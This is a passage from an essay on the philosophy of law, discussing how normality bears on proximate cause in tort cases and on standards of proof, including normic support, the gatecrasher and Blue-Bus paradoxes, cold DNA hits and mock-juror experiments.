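The related degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should expect, given the situations she considers possible and how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and one of them, nobody knows which, has a live bullet. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks the ten possibilities equally likely, each has blame 1/10. A court can replace what someone believed with what she should have believed. If a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him, and didn't know of the danger, the doctor has no blame relative to his own beliefs but a good deal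 relative to what he would have learned from the medical literature. This is close to foreseeability, yet it doesn't yield the Kentucky court's distinction either, because what the railway should have expected before the explosion was the same whatever Duerr intended when he struck the match.

### Do judges reason like everyone else?

Legal scholars disagree about what judges do when they name a proximate cause. Formalists hold that judges discover a fact about the world and base liability on it. Legal realists hold that judges first decide who should be liable and then call that person's act the proximate cause. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, a judge first considers how wrong or unusual each act was in itself, and this affects which act she regards as the cause, which in turn affects whom she holds liable.

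When the harm required both the defendant's conduct and a later event, Knobe and Shapiro's rule releases the defendant if the later event was more abnormal than the conduct. This supplies the cut-off that Halpern and Hitchcock's grading lacks. Bob's act releases Anne if he was malicious but not if he was careless. Knobe and Shapiro test the rule on the decisions collected in *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a standard American treatise. They chose it because its authors were legal realists, which reduces the risk of picking convenient cases. In each row of the table, the defendant was negligent.

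| What happens next | Is the defendant still liable? | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary wind spreads the defendant's fire | yes | yes |
| A second negligent driver injures someone helping at the crash | yes | yes |
| A rescuer acts negligently | yes, unless the rescue is "utterly foolhardy" | yes |
| A doctor treats the injury negligently | yes | yes |
| A nurse attacks the injured patient in revenge | no | yes |
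| Someone deliberately pushes the plaintiff into a hole the defendant dug | no | yes |
| Lightning strikes an oil tank the defendant failed to clean | yes | only if rarity is ignored |
| A burglar robs a safe that a hotel left unlocked | yes | no |
| A child darts in front of the defendant's speeding car | no | no |

The rule handles medical cases better than Hart and Honoré's principles do. In a 1937 Pennsylvania case, a driver broke a pedestrian's hip and a doctor treated the fracture badly. The driver was still liable for the further harm. To explain this, Hart and Honoré had to say that the doctor's negligence was not voluntary because he didn't intend the harm, even though he acted freely. In a 1918 Massachusetts case, a surgeon mixed up two hernia patients and operated on the wrong side. The railway that had caused the original injury was not liable for the harm from that operation,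 which Hart and Honoré attributed to the extreme abnormality of the surgeon's mistake. Knobe and Shapiro need only say that the surgeon's negligence was worse than the railway's, while the doctor's was no worse than the driver's.

If a negligent injury leads a person of sound mind to commit suicide, courts usually don't hold the defendant liable for the death, but they have done so when the defendant blackmailed, raped or tortured the victim. Knobe and Shapiro explain that suicide still carries a stigma, which makes it more abnormal than negligence but less abnormal than those crimes. Their explanation fits the pattern, but it also implies that courts should become more willing to hold negligent defendants liable as the stigma fades, and nobody has checked whether they have.

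The lightning case is harder to accept as support for Knobe and Shapiro's account. They count rarity as a kind of abnormality, and a lightning strike on a particular tank is very rare, so the strike should release the defendant from liability. They get the right answer by comparing only how wrong the events were. They don't explain when rarity counts, and since they ranked the events themselves, they could choose whichever kind of abnormality fitted the court's decision.

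Knobe and Shapiro's general rule for turning graded judgments of abnormality into verdicts also has a problem. Under this rule, an act is the legal cause if it is more abnormal than every other event necessary for the harm, so two equally negligent drivers would both escape liability. In practice, Knobe and Shapiro apply the more sensible rule that a defendant remains liable unless something more abnormal intervenes.

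Even this rule turns a small difference in judgment into a complete reversal in court. Suppose, in Icard and colleagues' sampling model, a negligent act has a 0.3 chance of coming to mind and a malicious one 0.1. Anne's causal strength is then 0.79 if Bob is also negligent and 0.73 if he is malicious. The result from Gill and colleagues' library story is consistent with this, since Brook's theft lowered Sam's rating by less when Sam had broken a rule himself. Defendants in negligence cases have nearly always done something wrong, so this smaller effect is the relevant one. The effect is in the direction the doctrine requires, but it doesn't explain why liability should disappear.

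Knobe and Shapiro compared court decisions with existing experiments and did not ask anyone to judge these cases. James Macleod's *Ordinary Causation* (2019) had studied ordinary judgment more directly by examining how people eligible for jury service understand causal wording in statutes. To test the rule itself, researchers would have to give such people the facts of cases like Watson's and ask them how abnormal each act was and whether the defendant caused the harm.

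### Foreseeability and policy

The Kentucky court explained its distinction by holding that the railway should have foreseen a careless match but could not have foreseen a malicious one. It did not mention degrees of fault. Prosser and Keeton state as a general principle that an intervening event releases the defendant only if it was unforeseeable.

Knobe and Shapiro reply that courts have to stretch the meaning of "foreseeable" a long way. In a 1962 South Carolina case, a woman stopped to help after a collision, and a second careless driver further up the road caused another accident that sent a car sliding into her. The first driver remained liable, though hardly anyone would have predicted the second accident. Prosser and Keeton concede that foreseeability in such cases has "traveled a long way from its original meaning". The Kentucky court also stretches the term when it adds that a defendant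 is "not bound to anticipate the criminal acts of others". What a person is bound to anticipate depends on both what is likely and what it is fair to ask of her.

Knobe and Shapiro give a similar reason why courts should care about normality. A reasonable person plans for the normal ways in which things can go wrong. A driver should leave enough room in case the car in front brakes by mistake, but she need not bulletproof her car to drive through a dangerous area. If this is right, normality and foreseeability are closely related, and most cases cannot be used to distinguish them.

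A burglary is both rarer and more wrongful than forgetting to lock a safe, so under Knobe and Shapiro's rule it should relieve a hotel of liability for leaving the safe unlocked. Courts disagree. In a Virginia case of 1921, a train conductor missed a station and left an eighteen-year-old passenger to walk back along the tracks at night, and two men raped her. The railway was liable because its negligence consisted in exposing her to that danger. A theory based on foreseeable risk needs no exception for such cases. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, and theft is the risk that makes leaving a safe unlocked wrongful.

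Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people readily imagine a crime when they think about a duty meant to prevent it, so the burglar no longer displaces the hotel as a cause. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested this. The suggestion is plausible, but it makes normality depend on the duty's purpose, so the risk that the duty is meant to guard against explains much of the judgment.

They appeal to policy in the case of the child who runs into the road. They say that the driver's speed merely put the car in the wrong place at the wrong moment, and that a rule holding him liable would make wrongdoers insure everyone they happened to meet. They treat an old New York rule as a further exception. Under that rule, someone who negligently started a fire was liable only for the first building it burned. The court that adopted it in 1866 said openly that wider liability would be ruinous.

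A realist will ask why policy should explain only the exceptions. Judge William Andrews wrote in 1928 that when the law refuses to trace events beyond a certain point, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." Knobe and Shapiro answer with immunity cases. In many states, close relatives cannot sue each other for negligence, so a husband who drives drunk and runs over his wife owes her nothing. No judge would conclude that he didn't cause her injuries. A realist can respond that judges use causal language only when they lack a better explanation, and here the immunity rule provides one. But judges could then do without proximate cause, since they can always say that the defendant had no duty to prevent the harm. This is a good argument that "proximate cause" means something other than "liable", but policy may still guide judges in the difficult cases, where they do use the term.

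When two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house, the sampling model makes the more normal fire the stronger cause, which conflicts with common policy arguments. In *Cook v. Minneapolis*, an 1898 Wisconsin case, one fire came from the defendant's negligence and the other had an unknown origin, and the court released the defendant. Realists struggle to explain why a wrongdoer should benefit from such a coincidence. Most American courts now allow the wrongdoer to be held liable, partly to deter negligence. Knobe and Shapiro explain the disagreement by distinguishing two standards. The innocent fire seems more of a cause than the negligent one, but no more of a cause than it would have seemed if both had been innocent. Courts may differ about whether the first comparison is enough to release the wrongdoer. Because this explanation fits both outcomes, neither gives it much support.

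Even if judges follow ordinary judgment, they may be wrong to. *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* argues that the public's understanding does not determine legal concepts, because law is artificial and highly technical. Courts often say otherwise. The US Supreme Court appealed to the "common understanding" of causal words in *Burrage v. United States*, and judges frequently decline to explain such words to juries. Güver and Kneer, in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, point out that this practice assumes the legal and ordinary concepts match, while experiments show that ordinary judgments respond to factors that seem to have little to do with causation. For example, a juror might regard a driver as more of a cause of a crash because he was breaking his employer's dress code at the time. Halpern and Hitchcock's framework can represent her judgment by ranking the breach as abnormal,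 but no lawyer could defend the dress code's relevance to the crash.

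## Can normality say when a case has been proved?

A court has to find out what happened, usually from incomplete evidence, before it can ask which act caused a harm. In civil cases, common-law courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers usually read as a probability above 50 per cent. In criminal cases, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and theorists who want a number often suggest 90 or 95 per cent. Courts' decisions don't always match these thresholds.

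In February 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She didn't get a clear look at the bus, and there were no other witnesses. Rapid Transit was the only company that ran a line on that street, so the bus was probably its own, though it could have been private or chartered. She sued the company and lost, and in 1945 the state's highest court upheld the decision. Justice Spalding wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her claim somewhat, but that "this was not enough". In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith asks what other kind of chances there could be and gives an answer based on normality.

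The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had made the puzzle sharper in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for gatecrashing. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1 per cent, which meets the civil standard, yet almost everyone thinks he should win. (By the same argument the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.)

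Raising the percentage doesn't remove the puzzle. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann lowers the number who paid to 300, so the chance that the man gatecrashed is 70 per cent. He compares this with a case where a police officer testifies that she saw the man climb the fence. He puts the probability of gatecrashing given her testimony at about 70 per cent too, but there the court should find against the man. In a criminal example by Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and the prosecution charges one picked at random. He is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people who have written about the case would acquit him.

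### Doubts that need a story

Smith had already used normic support to explain why the odds alone don't entitle anyone to believe that a lottery ticket has lost. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the claim to be false than for it to be true.

Suppose a bus injures someone and the Blue-Bus company owns 90 per cent of the buses in town. The table compares this percentage with an eyewitness's testimony.

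| Evidence | How it could be true if another company's bus was responsible | Normic support? |
|---|---|---|
| An eyewitness says it was a Blue-Bus bus | She lied or hallucinated, or the other bus carried a Blue-Bus logo | yes |
| 90 per cent of the buses belong to Blue-Bus | The bus was one of the other 10 per cent | no |

If the witness is wrong, something must have gone wrong, so every world in which she is wrong has a rank above 0. Nothing has gone wrong if the bus was one of the other 10 per cent, so given the percentage alone, "Blue-Bus" and "another company" both have rank 0, just as each ticket's winning does in a fair lottery. Smith thinks most people would put the witness's reliability below 90 per cent, so normic support can favour the less probable claim.

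Smith later restated the point in terms of doubt in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*. If a man leaves a shopping centre with unpaid goods in his bag, anyone who doubts his guilt has to suppose something more, perhaps that someone planted them or that they fell in when he bumped into a shelf. Smith calls this an active doubt. Someone who doubts the prisoner's guilt has a passive doubt, because they need only suppose that he is the one who took no part. On Smith's account every passive doubt is reasonable, so the prosecution must leave none. An active doubt is likely to seem unreasonable if there is no evidence for the explanation behind it.

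Evidence can come with a percentage without being merely statistical. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, given that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. The figure is the same as in the Blue-Bus example, but Smith argues that a logo normically supports a claim about ownership, whatever number comes with it. Whether it does depends on how the other 10 per cent came to carry the logo, which the percentage doesn't show. If someone had stolen or repainted those trucks, a misleading logo would need explaining, but if other firms routinely ran trucks under the Hertz name, it would need no more explanation than a bus from the smaller company.

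### Building a standard of proof

Smith proposes that a court should find against a defendant only if the total evidence normically supports the claim. A court could add other conditions. The cautious version of the proposal keeps the high threshold for criminal trials and the lower one for civil trials, and requires normic support in both. It can therefore only make verdicts against defendants harder to obtain.

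A bolder version drops the thresholds. One body of evidence supports a claim more strongly than another if it would be less normal for the first to be misleading, and a criminal conviction could require stronger support than a civil verdict. Silva's *Legal Standards of Proof* reports that Smith, in a later paper on civil liability, took seriously both a threshold below 50 per cent in some cases and no threshold at all. But a standard that comes in degrees needs an ordering that can compare different kinds of error. If a lying witness and a forged letter are incomparable in normality, as a healthy penguin and a sparrow with a broken wing may be, there is no fact about which evidence is stronger.

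Ranks do have one advantage over probabilities. A plaintiff often has to prove several things, for example that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance of both is only 49 per cent, so she could prove every part of her case even though the whole is probably false. In a ranked ordering, evidence that normically supports each part also normically supports all of them together.

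The same feature is a weakness when there are many possible sources of error, as with the inspected machine parts. Bad light, tiredness, a leading question and many other things could each distort a witness's report. Even if at least one of them probably did, her report keeps its normic support, because any particular error would need explaining. Ross (2022) makes a similar point in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* about a dilapidated car, whose breakdowns call for explanation although they happen often. Smith grants that convicting on such testimony would be highly questionable and takes this as a reason to keep a probability threshold as well, though he leaves open whether a stronger normic standard could serve the same purpose.

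### DNA, fingerprints and faces

Smith presents his standard mainly as a way to make sense of what courts already do, so it matters which verdicts it forbids. He accepts that it forbids convictions that rest only on a "cold hit", where police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. An innocent person's profile may match because of a laboratory error or a plot to frame him, but it may also match by chance, and a chance match needs no further explanation.

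Courts have allowed such convictions. In *State v. Toomes*, a 2005 Tennessee rape case, only a cold hit identified the defendant, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. The chance that an unrelated person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion, depending on the population used for comparison. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if the possibility of coincidence removes normic support here, it does so in nearly every case. Nobody has shown scientifically that fingerprints are unique, and an eyewitness can pick out the wrong man because he happens to look like the culprit. Smith's standard would then forbid convictions based on most of the evidence that courts use to identify people.

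One of two repairs Di Bello considers is to make normic support social, so that evidence supports a claim if its source would owe the defendant an explanation for an error. An eyewitness who says "that's the man" would owe one, but an expert who says only that two profiles match would not, if the match was a coincidence. This repair still blocks convictions that rest on DNA or fingerprints alone. Di Bello also thinks the eyewitness and the expert differ only in how boldly they speak, since no witness has evidence that fits just one person.

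His preferred repair makes normic support relative to the information available. Before anyone has examined a cold hit, a false match would call for an explanation, such as a mislabelled sample, so the match supports guilt. But if the lawyers then rule out mislabelling, contamination and framing, coincidence is the only way left for the defendant to be innocent. On Smith's view coincidence needs no explanation, so the match would no longer support guilt.

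To avoid this result, Di Bello counts a coincidental match as an explanation. The claim that two people share a profile adds something to the claim that the defendant is innocent, whereas the claim that the bus just happened to belong to the smaller company only repeats that it did. This distinction is weak, since a few details about the smaller company's timetable would also add information. The important question is whether a situation *requires* an explanation, and Di Bello shows more clearly that a coincidence can supply one than that a false match requires one.

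Di Bello also uses his version to explain why courts should care about normality. Cross-examination tests the ways evidence could have gone wrong, and there is nothing of this kind to test in a bare percentage. Blue-Bus can still produce its own evidence, perhaps that its buses had few accidents last year. But it can't show that the 90 per cent figure misled the court through some fault, as it could with a lying witness.

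In his 2021 reply, Smith kept his account unchanged. He conceded the point about fingerprints and mentioned Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. In 2004, four FBI experts matched Mayfield's print to one on a bag connected with the Madrid bombings. The authorities held him for two weeks, until Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched. But Smith denied that all eyewitnesses are alike.

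| Evidence of identity | Could it be wrong by pure chance? | Normic support? |
|---|---|---|
| A cold hit on DNA or fingerprints | yes | no |
| The defendant fits a bystander's description | yes | no |
| The defendant's sister, who was dining with him, says he attacked another diner | no | yes |
| A stranger recognises him but can't say how | the court can't tell | yes, unless questioning shows that she relied on a general description |

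*People v. Collins* (1968) tests the second row. A witness to a robbery in California described a blonde white woman with a ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Janet and Malcolm Collins fitted the description and owned a yellow car. A mathematics instructor testified that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of matching, and the jury convicted them. The appeal court reversed the conviction. It objected that the figure had no foundation, and calculated that even if it were right, there was about a 40 per cent chance that at least one other couple in the area matched. Smith's standard would rule out the conviction however small that chance was.

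The last row of the table is the most common kind of identification by a stranger, and Smith's treatment of it is the least secure. A juror who doesn't know what the witness noticed has only the witness's word. If that word is false, there must be an explanation, such as that the witness relied on too little. Yet the juror knows that people recognise strangers by their looks and that different people can look alike. If a DNA expert announced "he left this sample" without mentioning profiles, his word would also have normic support until someone asked how he knew. Evidence then seems to have more support when the court knows less about its grounds. Smith can answer that trusting a witness is different from weighing her grounds, but his account then depends on a theory of trust as well as on normality.

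Smith also describes a weaker relation, approximate normic support, which holds if it is highly probable that an error would have some special explanation. If a cold hit incriminates an innocent person, a laboratory error or a plot is far more likely than a coincidence, so cold hits meet this condition but the prison yard evidence does not. This relation has the same fault as the unrepaired version of Di Bello's proposal. As a laboratory eliminates more of its errors, coincidence accounts for a larger share of false matches, so better laboratory work could leave the evidence without this support.

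### Luis at the bullfight

Blome-Tillmann objects instead that some percentages do provide normic support. Suppose 98 per cent of insect species are under threat from climate change, but the bark beetle isn't. Most people would want to know why. So the percentage, together with the fact that the bark beetle is an insect, normically supports the false claim that the beetle is under threat. If someone drew an insect at random and got a bark beetle, that would need no explanation. The rodeo and prison yard cases seem to support Smith because the plaintiff or prosecutor in them picks someone at random.

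Smith could answer that the difference lies in what people know about insects. They assume that a common cause threatens nearly all insects, so an exception must have something that protects it. That answer helps less with Blome-Tillmann's legal example. The organisers of a bullfight find that only 300 of the 1,000 people present paid, and that activists against bullfighting left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. Photographs show Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, in the audience. In surveys, 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities.

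If Luis gatecrashed, the protest explains why he was there. If he paid, there must be some other explanation, perhaps that his sister was one of the bullfighters or that he was researching a term paper. The evidence therefore makes gatecrashing probable and seems to give it normic support, but it would be wrong to find against him.

Silva reports a referee's objection that an explanation can be harder to find without being more necessary. Luis had some reason for attending in either case, and the organisers merely find one reason easier to guess. Silva accepts that this casts doubt on the example and builds a stronger one, in which Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for fifteen years. The guards recognise the family and almost always refuse them entry, and the relative who has come to protest then almost always gets in without paying. Luis has never been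 seen at a bullfight before. If he paid this time, how he got past the guards needs explaining.

Silva's remedy is to require what he calls goal-directed normic support, which has to come from knowledge of a disposition that a person or device has as part of functioning properly. Someone who has watched her mother lock the car thousands of times knows that her mother intends to lock it and acts on her intentions, so an unlocked car would need explaining. The police officer at the rodeo has a disposition to recognise what she sees, so her testimony meets the requirement. Nobody knows of any such disposition in the randomly chosen prisoner. The evidence about Luis shows only that his upbringing might have given him a disposition to gatecrash.

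The remedy may not work even for the example that motivated it. The guards have a disposition to recognise the family's faces, just as the officer has a disposition to recognise people climbing fences. If her disposition is enough, it is unclear why theirs isn't, since their reliability is the main reason it would be hard to explain Luis having paid. The remedy may also be unnecessary. Silva assumes that courts should not use facts about someone's family to find against that person. He also discusses Jack, a habitual thief who was one of only two customers in a shop when a watch disappeared. He says there that his standard applies only to admissible evidence, and that courts may exclude evidence of Jack's character. If courts exclude the evidence about Luis's family for similar reasons, Smith's original standard gives the right result too.

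### Ruling out error

Blome-Tillmann concludes instead that a verdict should depend on knowledge. A court can't know from bare percentages that a particular person gatecrashed, because a correct verdict would be right by luck. Other theorists require something weaker than knowledge but different from normality.

David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre proposed in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it would have been different if the claim had been false. If another company's bus had hit the victim, Blue-Bus would still have owned 90 per cent of the buses, but an honest witness would have said something else. Smith objects that a court may properly rely on a witness who, unknown to anyone, would have lied if the claim had been false. The court also can't check sensitivity without already knowing whether the claim is true. Suppose looters carry 99 stolen televisions out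 of a shop and one customer carries out a television he has paid for. The evidence that Joe was carrying a television is sensitive if he stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home with nothing, but not if he is the customer.

Georgi Gardiner holds that proof requires evidence that rules out the relevant possibilities of error. Ho (2025) notes in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?* that Gardiner doesn't think this amounts to requiring knowledge. Blome-Tillmann, following David Lewis, says that evidence rules out a world if one wouldn't have that evidence there. In ordinary worlds where the man at the rodeo paid, the officer doesn't testify that he climbed the fence, so her testimony rules them out. Worlds where she lies remain, but they aren't relevant without some reason to suspect her. The figure of 70 per cent is the same in many ordinary worlds where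 he paid, so it doesn't rule those out.

This view depends on what "relevant" means. If it means "as normal as any other world that fits the evidence", the view coincides with normic support. If it depends on something else, such as how far-fetched a possibility is, a court could treat a coincidence with odds of 1 in 5 billion as irrelevant and convict on a cold hit. But then the view's defenders have to explain why a prison yard with 5 billion prisoners, one of them innocent, would not be enough for a conviction. If they appeal to the size of the number, they bring back the probability threshold that the theory was meant to replace.

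All these accounts face the objection that they would make verdicts less accurate. In a 2021 paper that Ross discusses, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher accuse philosophers of fetishism for preferring a less accurate legal system so that its verdicts can have some special status. If prosecutors tried every prisoner in the yard separately, courts using a normic standard would acquit 99 killers to protect one innocent man. Ross replies that an extra requirement for conviction can't increase the number of innocent people convicted, but he agrees that the objection about acquitting the guilty is serious. He answers that a criminal trial holds someone to account on society's behalf, and that people must be able to see its verdicts as legitimate. He argues that a guilty verdict is appropriate only if it would be rational to believe outright that the defendant is guilty.

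Ho agrees that conviction requires justified belief, but adds that a judge asks what anyone would be justified in believing on the admissible evidence, whatever the judge personally believes. This reasoning applies less well to civil courts, which allow verdicts on evidence too weak for outright belief. So the case for a normic standard is weaker in Betty Smith's lawsuit than in the prison yard case. On Ross's answer, it also matters how people outside philosophy judge such evidence.

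### What mock jurors do

The psychologist Gary Wells turned the bus puzzle into experiments in 1992. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) gives the wording of two versions. Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind, sues the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only the Blue Bus and Grey Bus companies use the road. In one version, an investigator compares the tyre tracks with all ten buses of each company, and they match eight blue buses and two grey ones. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and his records are right 80 per cent of the time for buses of either colour.

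Both stories make it 80 per cent likely that a blue bus was responsible, if the companies use the road equally. Participants estimated similar probabilities in both cases, well above 50 per cent. But those who heard from the attendant were far more likely to find the company liable, and only a small minority did so on the statistics alone. Psychologists call this the Wells effect. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, describe it as the difference between an 80 per cent chance that the defendant did something and 80 per cent reliable evidence that he did it. Confusion about the legal rule doesn't seem to cause the effect. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, reports that mock jurors set aside Canada's "more likely than not" standard even when both the standard and the evidence were clear and precise.

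Researchers have tested several explanations, which Tripp summarises:

| Proposed explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence affects a verdict only if what jurors believe about the facts changes what they believe about the evidence (Wells) | Niedermeier and colleagues found against it |
| People prefer to rely on another person's belief | They accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a witness's |
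| People want someone to state a conclusion | Verdicts didn't differ reliably with and without a stated conclusion |
| People convict when it is hard to imagine the defendant's innocence | The most consistent support, but ratings of what people could imagine explained only part of the effect |
| People convict when they would be surprised to learn that the other company did it (Sykes and Johnson, 1999) | It helped explain verdicts when a witness said he believed a blue bus was responsible, but not when participants had only statistics |

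In her own experiment, Tripp tested whether verdicts take more deliberate thought than estimates of probability. She had 152 students remember a sequence of either two or seven colours while they judged the case. She tentatively concluded that verdicts depend on slower, deliberate thinking, but each of the sixteen conditions had only nine or ten students.

Normic support sorts Wells's two stories correctly. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant in one story made a mistake that needs explaining, while the tyre tracks in the other simply came from one of the two grey buses that match them. The explanation with the most support, ease of imagining innocence, is also close to Smith's distinction between active and passive doubts, because a possibility that needs no explanation should be easy to imagine. Spohn's ranks were also meant to grade surprise, but surprise and ease of imagining each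 explained only part of the results, and they are psychological states, not judgments about what requires explanation. On Smith's view, a rare event such as a lottery win can surprise someone without needing explanation.

Wells's explanation also correctly predicts that people will treat the two stories differently, for nearly the same reason. A juror who decides that the grey company did it must disbelieve the attendant's record but can still believe the tyre report. Wells's explanation failed in later tests, however, so an account can fit these two stories and still be wrong about why people treat them differently.

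In surveys about lottery tickets, most of Ebert and colleagues' participants called a belief based on the odds justified, but few called it knowledge. Mock jurors' verdicts resemble the answers about knowledge, so they may follow judgments about knowledge rather than justification. This pattern fits Blome-Tillmann's proposal at least as well as Smith's. It is awkward for anyone who, like Ross and Ho, ties conviction to justified belief and also wants to follow ordinary usage of "justified".

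A better test would use a witness who openly bases his conclusion on a percentage. On Smith's account, such a witness adds no normic support, because the jurors can see that he has only the percentage to go on. If his saying "I believe it was a blue bus" made them more willing to find the company liable, the assertion itself would be affecting them. Researchers could also ask a separate group how much explanation each possible error would need, then check whether the answers predict verdicts in stories with equal probabilities.
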